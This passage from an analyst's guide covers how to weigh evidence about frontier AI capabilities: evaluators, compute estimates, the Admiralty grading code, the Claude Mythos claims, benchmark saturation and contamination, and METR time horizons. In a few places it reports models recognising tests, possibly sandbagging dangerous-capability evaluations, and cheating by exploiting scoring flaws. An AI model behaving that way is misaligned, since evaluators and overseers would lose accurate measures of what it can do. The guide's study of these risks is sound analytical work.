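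The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the government for CAISI to evaluate before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

Government testers have no model to sell, but they depend on others for access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models. The UK institute lost access to Mythos as a result, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. The department lifted the order after eighteen days.

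Testers can also run out of difficult tests. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* reports that by June the best models could complete every step of the institute's two main ranges on at least some attempts. A third, unreleased range was still too hard for them.

Private evaluators such as METR and Irregular also test models, usually by agreement with the developer. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gathered scores on Irregular's set of complete hacking tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2 percent of runs and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 16.6 percent, while Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro never succeeded. A shared test lets outsiders compare rival models, although in this case each developer published its own figures.

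A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing how it tested the model and what risks it found. Developers can test their models earlier and more thoroughly than anyone else, but they choose which tests to report and how to count success. On its own cyber ranges, OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts. The UK institute averages over single attempts. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time on each attempt would score 10 percent by the institute's rule, but would have about an 81 percent chance of passing by OpenAI's (1 − 0.9^16). Both figures would be accurate, so an analyst should record the scoring rule with each score.

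### Chips, electricity and buildings

Data centres are hard to hide, and developers need them before they can train a large model. An analyst can estimate a site's electricity supply from planning permits, substations and the cooling equipment visible in satellite photographs, and then work out roughly how much training the site could support.

Suppose a site draws 500 megawatts and each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, needs 2 kilowatts. The site can then run about 250,000 chips. If each chip performs a million billion useful calculations a second, 100 days of training comes to about 2 × 10²⁷ calculations. If the company uses nine-tenths of the site to serve customers, the training total is a tenth of that. Photographs do not show that split, so the estimate is best treated as an upper limit on the training done at that one site.

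Chip sales records can mislead because buyers resell and smuggle chips. At a June 2026 hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said federal prosecutors alleged that people had unlawfully diverted billions of dollars' worth of chips and servers to China (Senate Banking Committee, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks*, 2026). She added that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had said there was no evidence of diversion. Huang had an obvious interest in the question, and by December he had come to believe that smuggling was happening (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). An estimate of Chinese computing power based only on legal exports would probably be too low.

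Better records may become available. Sen. Mark Warner has proposed making data centres disclose their electricity use, water use and backup generators (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda*, 2026). The disclosures are meant to inform local communities, but analysts could use them too.

### Papers, usage records and insiders

Research papers show which methods a company was working on some months earlier. A halt in publishing can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The same inference is weaker for AI companies, which also stop publishing to protect ordinary trade secrets. Job notices can reveal a new project before any paper does, but they show what a company hopes to do, which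 may be far from what it achieves.

Records of real use show what people manage to do with a model outside the laboratory, which tests miss. The most detailed records are the logs of companies that sell access to models over the internet. According to a letter published by Sen. Hassan's office, which cites Anthropic's own report, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the work in a September 2025 cyberattack without human involvement. Outsiders can check parts of such an account against what victims find on their computers, but only the provider can see the full conversation between the attacker and the model.

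*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that this source will deteriorate. Attackers can run open-weight models, whose files anyone can copy, on their own machines, where no provider keeps logs. They can also split an attack among several companies' models so that each company sees only a fragment. Investigators can examine the malicious software left behind, but victims seldom publish it, and the essay cites a US Justice Department finding that people report only 15 percent of cybercrime to the police. Criminals' conversations are a poor substitute. A study of forum posts from the first half of 2025 found most of the writers sceptical about AI, but the most skilled attackers rarely post there, and models have improved a great deal since.

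Insiders may be the only early source on an AI company's internal model, as defectors were on Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program. Employees' accounts may be biased because they hold shares in the company or fear what it is building, and many employees know only their own team's work. A statement about a particular test result is worth more than a general impression because someone else can later confirm or refute it.

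### Who may examine internal models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gives the National Security Agency (NSA) the main role in judging models' hacking ability. The order calls for a classified set of tests, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Those partners may get a model long before the public does, although press reports often describe the period as a month before public release. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licensing.

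Outsiders cannot tell how demanding this process is. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that, in August, the White House had no plans to publish the framework. A coalition asked the president to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Five senators asked which agencies judge models, what standards they use, and whether independent experts may take part (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

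The NSA also has an AI Security Center. Under the bill explained in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the centre would run a three-year trial of sharing intelligence on threats with developers. It would also provide a test-bed where academic and private researchers could examine models before deployment.

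American intelligence agencies cannot freely spy on American developers to fill the gaps. Executive Order 12333, which has governed the agencies since 1981, counts most companies incorporated in the United States as "United States persons" and restricts what the agencies may collect about them. The Senate bill would tighten some limits by narrowing the legal definition of intelligence to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and by stating that the director of national intelligence has no power to issue subpoenas. Even on foreign attempts to steal American AI, the committee tells officials to ask companies for information "voluntarily". It is less clear how the agencies' leaders understand their limits. One senator, quoted by Capitol Releases, said General Joshua Rudd, now head of the NSA, would not answer yes or no when asked whether he would insist on a warrant before targeting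 people in the United States.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. How much the auditors could learn about what the models can do depends largely on whether they may run tests, because reading a company's safety procedures would tell them little.

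The European Union has stronger legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026). The outlet later reported that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers tests of unreleased models. If they are right, the Commission has the least power over the models that outsiders know least about.

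### How far internal models are ahead

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same family with more safeguards, on 9 June. The public therefore waited at least nine weeks for a comparable model, and longer counting from when Anthropic's staff first had one. Epoch AI estimates that in hacking ability, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general release, was about three months ahead. This suggests a somewhat larger gap of about four months. The 90 percent intervals are 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5, so the true gap could be close to zero or more than twice the estimate.

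Developers sometimes publish an internal model's work without releasing the model. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026. Mathematicians can check a proof without seeing the model that wrote it, so the manuscripts are unusually good evidence that the ability exists. They are poorer evidence of how often the model succeeds, because outsiders mainly see the problems it solved.

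*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported in November that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. That agrees with the other evidence, but "far more powerful" is not a measurement. None of this evidence shows whether a developer already has a model that can complete half of a set of month-long software projects. The most useful new evidence would be a test of an internal model on such projects, run or at least observed by someone outside the company.

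### The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026) calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" in its annual threat assessment, released in March, and gives it about a page. Besides the judgments described earlier, the assessment says that China aims to overtake the United States in AI by 2030 and is spreading AI at home and abroad, using its large talent pool, data and government money. It also says that advanced chips are the basis of the most capable models and that humans must keep control of the machines.

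Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) points out that AI is more prominent in this edition than in the previous two. But the 2024 edition also warned that governments would probably use generative AI for repression abroad, and this one barely mentions disinformation or election interference. The reduced coverage does not necessarily mean that these threats have disappeared.

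The AI section offers almost no evidence for its judgments. It cites no source, gives no measurements of any model and states no probabilities or confidence levels. Other parts of the document are more specific, putting al-Qa'ida's membership at "probably" between 15,000 and 28,000 and projecting that the number of missiles threatening the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The section on cyber threats, published three weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos, does not mention AI.

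The agencies may have much better evidence in their classified version. Readers of the public version should treat its statements on AI as official opinions and look for the evidence elsewhere. China's 2030 goal, for instance, is easy to confirm because the Chinese government published it in 2017.

At the Senate hearing on the assessment, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, gave an example of an AI-assisted attack. Defense One describes it as a Chinese extortion operation in August 2025 against governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic had published a case that month with a very similar list of victims, and attributed it to a cybercriminal without naming a country. If it was the same case, the government's example came from a company's incident report, and the attribution to China was added later.

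### The Admiralty code

NATO forces and many police services still use a two-part grading system named after British naval intelligence. Analysts give each report a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
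| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The letter reflects the source's record and access, and the number reflects how well the information agrees with other evidence. A good source's mistaken report might be graded B4, while a habitual liar's report would be E1 if other sources confirmed it. F and 6 mean the analyst lacks grounds for a grade, so an F source could turn out to be excellent. American analysts could not question Curveball themselves before the Iraq war, so F would have suited him better than any letter implying a known record.

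In practice, analysts find it hard to keep the two judgments apart, and the second symbol adds no information if it always matches the first. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968), in *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment*, found that the letter and the number usually matched in grades from a US Army field exercise. For example, information from a B source mostly got a 2.

Readers also disagree about what the grades mean. Samet (1975), in *Quantitative Interpretation of Two Qualitative Scales Used to Rate Military Intelligence*, asked Army intelligence officers what probability of truth they assigned to various grades. Their answers varied widely, and they gave more weight to the number than to the letter.

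*Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 25 and 27 professional analysts. The analysts saw combinations of a letter grade, a number grade and a secrecy level, and estimated how likely the information was to be accurate. When the letter and number conflicted, the analysts agreed less with one another and with their own earlier answers to the same combination. Labelling information as secret made no significant difference.

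The samples were small, and both Samet's study and the recent experiments tested how people read grades, so they don't establish how often two analysts would give the same report the same grade. But the system works worst on mixed cases such as B4, where separate grades should be most useful. A sentence explaining each grade would help, since a reader who disagrees with the analyst's "fairly reliable" could at least see the reason for it.

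### Grading the claims about Claude Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it wrote that the model showed "a leap" in finding software vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them. The company had the best access to the model, but it also had reasons to exaggerate, because a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive to customers and investors. CSIS is a respected research centre, but its *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* repeats Anthropic's account of flaws in every major operating system and web browser, so it doesn't add a second observation.

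Finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and breaking into a defended network are different abilities, and much of the apparent conflict over Mythos comes from confusing them. The evidence is strongest for writing exploits. Epoch AI based its estimate that Mythos is seven months ahead of trend on an index of about fifteen hacking benchmarks. One of the tests that contributed most was Anthropic's own, so the index is not fully independent of the company. But the UK institute ran its own tests and also found a step up. Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, one of the institute's ranges, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. Epoch AI could not include that result in its index, so it counts as additional evidence.

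The evidence that Mythos is much better at finding flaws is weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was providing up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter.

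Some of the disagreement arose because people were judging different versions of the model. Several evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in capability. People who said Mythos was nothing special were correct about that version, but Anthropic's partners received a different one in April.

The most alarming claim came from Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June. Warner said General Rudd had told him that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and had needed only hours to do it. The committee's webcast is the first-hand record of Warner's remark, but it is only second-hand evidence of what Rudd told him. Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from an industry association, two think tanks and a research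 institute, and none from the NSA. Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of new models at the time, and in July he announced a bill to require it.

Twelve days after the hearing, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a milder account. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) quotes the official as confirming that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in secret systems within hours, but adding that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*, wrote that the remark should not be taken literally and that leaving out caveats had been a mistake.

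The UK tests do not settle the matter. They showed that Mythos could carry out attacks with many steps on vulnerable networks, but Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, reports that the institute could not determine whether it could attack well-defended ones. One reasonable set of grades would be:

| Claim | Source | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos is much better than earlier models at writing exploits | Anthropic | B1 | The UK institute's tests agree |
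| Mythos is much better at finding flaws | Anthropic | B3 | Heavier spending could explain the surge |
| Mythos broke into almost all classified systems in hours | Warner, relaying Rudd | C4 | Second-hand, and the unnamed official describes something weaker |
| Mythos found flaws in secret systems within hours | Unnamed US official | F2 | Readers cannot check the official's record, but the claim fits the other evidence |

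Another analyst might give Warner a B, since his position gives him good access to the heads of the intelligence agencies. The low credibility rating matters more because it applies to the literal claim of a break-in. A single grade for "the Mythos story" would have hidden the difference between that claim and the well-supported claim about exploits.

### Why repeated reports count once

In June, news readers could easily have thought that many people had confirmed the break-in. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026) carried a Reuters summary of the Associated Press story, under a line that attributed Warner's words directly to the NSA's chief. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* presented Warner as "another witness", although he had witnessed only a conversation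 about the break-in. Social media users described his remark as a confirmation by the NSA. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* was more careful and noted that no government agency had publicly confirmed the break-in.

All these reports trace back to two people, Warner and the unnamed official, who were apparently describing the same tests. Their accounts together are fairly good evidence that the tests took place and found something. But if both relied on the NSA's account of what the model did, they cannot confirm each other on that point.

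Suppose an analyst thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a report of this quality is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true. One report raises the probability to 75 percent, and four independent reports raise it to almost 99 percent, because the odds multiply to 81 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). Four articles repeating one remark by Warner leave it at 75 percent, because once he had spoken, journalists would have written them whether or not he was right. An analyst should therefore trace each report to the person or instrument that made the original observation before counting it as separate evidence.

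## What benchmarks and expert impressions measure

Most numerical claims about AI are based on benchmarks, which an analyst can treat like any other measuring instrument. A thermometer that stops at 50 degrees cannot show which of two hot ovens is hotter, and one that was just held in a warm hand reads too high. Benchmarks have similar limits and errors, and so do experts when their impressions are used as measurements.

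### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, reached that point in 14 months. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13 percent, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* noted that its lead of one problem over the next-best model was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 percent in spring 2026. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, which the newsletter Latent Space described as "completely saturating" the test. That score matches 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private, so a better model could solve only one more.

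The test itself also changed in June 2026, when Epoch released a new version that fixed errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath's problems. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and dropped 7, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If all 19 of those problems had counted correct answers as wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 62 percent on the old Tier 4. The early scores were therefore probably a little low, but even on that extreme assumption the original 5 percent would rise only to about 8 percent. Faulty tests seem to be common. When Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks from various sources, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

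A model can saturate a mathematics benchmark without having mastered mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3 percent. The same model scores nearly 100 percent on another hard mathematics test, so an analyst who saw only one of the results would badly misjudge its ability.

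### Contamination

Contamination means that a model has trained on a test's questions or answers, so its score partly reflects memory. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have documented contamination in widely used tests. It also finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and recommends secret test sets and regular new questions.

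One check is to compare problems a developer could have seen with problems it could not. FrontierMath suits this because OpenAI paid for it and holds many of the solutions, while Epoch keeps the rest to itself. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the results for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| | Solutions OpenAI has | Solutions Epoch held back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (290 problems) | 52% | 42% |
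| Tier 4 (48 problems) | 25% | 55% |

If OpenAI's model had memorised answers, it should have scored higher in the left-hand column. It scored higher there on the easier tiers but lower on Tier 4, and neither difference was statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but Epoch had held back only 53 solutions in the easier tiers. A rough calculation for those tiers puts the model's true score on problems OpenAI had seen anywhere from 25 points higher to 5 points lower than its score on the rest. The check would have revealed widespread memorising but could easily have missed a smaller effect.

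### Weak elicitation

Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. In early 2026 an AI model solved an open mathematics problem. When Epoch then ran the problem through its own scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps, three more models solved it, according to AI Beat's *When an AI writes the math paper* (2026).

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake when Epoch asked it to act as the researcher. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, so low that 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If the models would otherwise have solved 60 percent of the tasks, and the cut-offs fell at random, the measured score would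 have been about 47 percent.

The evaluator METR spends much of its effort on avoiding such errors. Its staff first try a new model on a small practice set, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, kept separate so that they don't tune the scaffold to the test. Reviewers check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. This process usually takes at least one or two weeks, which is one reason careful scores come out later than first impressions.

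### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell a test from ordinary use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a thousand prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Models have changed a good deal since then, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported more signs that the model knew when someone was evaluating it.

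Whether a model recognises that it is being tested hardly matters for ordinary mathematics problems. FrontierMath's instructions describe the question as challenging and explain the scoring, so the test is not hidden. Recognition matters more when testers want to know how a model behaves unobserved, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability, which would make the score too low however good the tools and instructions were.

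### An index that joins many benchmarks

Since single benchmarks wear out, Epoch combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The chance that a model succeeds depends on the model's ability, θ, minus the task's difficulty, d:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

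The number a sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 percent. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Models with scores on both an old test and a new one place the two tests on the same scale, so the scale remains usable after the old test is saturated.

Suppose a is 1, an old benchmark has difficulty 0 and a new one has difficulty 4. A model with ability 2 would score 88 percent on the old benchmark and 12 percent on the new one. A model with ability 4 would score 98 percent on the old one and 50 percent on the new one. The same improvement adds 10 points on the old benchmark and 38 on the new one, so a small rise near the top of a saturated benchmark can hide a large gain in ability.

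A single number works best when a model that is better at one kind of task is also better at the others, which is not always true. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra came first on the index with 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on a version built from mathematics tests alone, but on the software version it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. For the example question about month-long software projects, the software score is the better one to follow.

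The values also change over time. By 23 October 2026, Fable 5.1 had a value of 166, the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The most likely reason is that newly added results shifted the fitted scale, so an analyst should compare only values published on the same date.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* makes the deeper objection that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another, much as a race result can give the finishing order without the times. The index's steps are equal only in the odds of passing tests, so a step from 160 to 165 could matter far more or far less in practice than one from 150 to 155.

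### METR's time horizon

METR uses a unit that is easier to interpret. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It then fits a curve of the same shape as the one above, with human time standing in for difficulty:

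P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the horizon, t is the length of the task, and b is the slope for each doubling of length. Suppose a model has an 8-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6. A 32-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23 percent. The same model would have an 80 percent chance of success on tasks of about 1.6 hours.

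People often misread the measure. An 8-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems also do not count as a thousand-hour task, because many workers could split them up.

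Horizons have grown quickly, and so has the uncertainty about them. The February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap of over a year of progress if horizons double every four months. Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she does not take the exact 12-hour figure literally. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people at least 16 hours, so METR warned that readings above that level were unreliable.

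In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues with much longer tasks. Relaying a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

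A month-long project takes about 160 hours of work. If "a working week" means a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, and the slope is again 0.6, a model would complete about 23 percent of such projects, less than the half specified in the example question.

### How far to trust the horizon

Some of the doubt concerns the human completion times. METR's analysis treats each one as exact, although some come from only a few attempts and others are estimates for tasks that nobody finished. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons under different assumptions. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, so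 the trend looks much more reliable than any single horizon estimate. For a 40-hour horizon, the systematic error would give a range of 17 to 92 hours, and the predicted success rate on month-long projects would range from about 13 to 38 percent.

Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, points out that METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 59 minutes even though it solved about 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours. The model had failed every task lasting two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going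 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR also found an error of its own, and correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

More data would shrink most of these errors but would not make the tasks more like real work. METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Its researchers found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who knows the code. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat* expects longer tests to cost exponentially more and measure less, because most jobs that take a person over 16 hours are not self-contained. Transformer's *Against the METR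 graph* objects to how often people share the chart as a sign that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers. The chart alone cannot support that conclusion, since it covers mainly software, and horizons in other fields could be many times longer or shorter.

### Scores and useful work

Epoch has tested how well benchmark scores predict performance on its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks that its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100 percent meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026 the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Every piece of work would have needed revision or been sent back to the model.

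The following month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index. The benchmarks in the index may miss something that Epoch's staff value, or a few tasks from one small organisation may have happened to suit Fable 5.2. The study is too small to tell which. The averages also understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do, because Epoch drops tasks once a model does them well enough. For example, it removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually succeeded at the first attempt.

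The models' mistakes are more informative than their average scores. Asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 put so much into the chart that readers would have missed the point, while a human designer drew a simple one. In the November tests, models relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. In its newest tasks, METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

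Results also depend on how complete the work has to be. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of projects that last several weeks, has 91 tasks built from thousands of emails, messages and data files. The Decoder reports in *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on just 3 percent of them. A model could score this low and still meet most of the criteria. If a task had 20 independent criteria, a model that met each one 84 percent of the time would meet all 20 on only 3 percent of tasks. Depending on the remaining faults, a person might fix them in an afternoon or have to start again. The example question doesn't specify a scoring rule.

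The Remote Labor Index uses paid freelance projects and asks human judges whether a client would accept the result. The best system passed 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out, and Fable 5 later passed 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The testers switched to newer models and a stronger scaffold at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the models.

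### Expert impressions

People can misjudge how much AI helps them, even in work they know well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues, describes a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025. Sixteen developers brought 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for years, and each task was randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

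These were skilled people judging work they had just finished, and on average they were wrong even about the direction of the effect. The economists and AI researchers METR consulted did no better, having predicted time savings of nearly 40 percent.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. In February 2026 METR reported that returning developers took about 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits about 4 percent less, though both results were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true time savings were probably larger, because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and kept the tasks best suited to it out of the trial.

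METR has since moved from timing individual developers to assessing a whole company. In November 2026 it concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Like a minister who receives an intelligence judgment without the reports behind it, outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

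Experienced users are better at spotting particular faults than at estimating overall effects. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI and tried Fable 5.2 before its launch, thinks it is close to matching most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. But in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) also finds that it still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks. Because these weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, they are harder to describe and presumably harder to turn into a benchmark. Latent Space's writers, who also had early access, called GPT-6 Astra a fully capable AI engineer. Developers choose who gets early access, and a reviewer may hope to be invited again, so an analyst should give more weight to the faults these users report than to their praise.

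To make impressions more useful, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* suggests that workers pick some real tasks from their jobs and regularly judge how well AI does them. The judgments are still subjective, but using the same tasks each time makes it much harder to remember last year's model as worse than it was.

### What to record beside a score

An analyst should write down four things beside any score, starting with the elicitation used and the money, tokens or time spent. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 percent on a test of computer use at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes for an earlier model. Without the times, a reader could not rule out that the newer model scored higher because it worked for longer.

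The analyst should also note who could have seen the test and whether the score is a lower bound. A score is usually a lower bound if better tools or a larger budget might have raised it. But if the model had seen the answers or cheated, the score may be higher than the model would get on new problems. The table gives examples of such notes.

| Score | Elicitation | Cost | Test exposure | Lower bound? |
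|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra: 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Epoch's standard set-up lets models run Python code | Up to 1 million tokens per problem | OpenAI has some of the problems | Yes for mathematical ability, unless exposure helped; the test has almost no room left |
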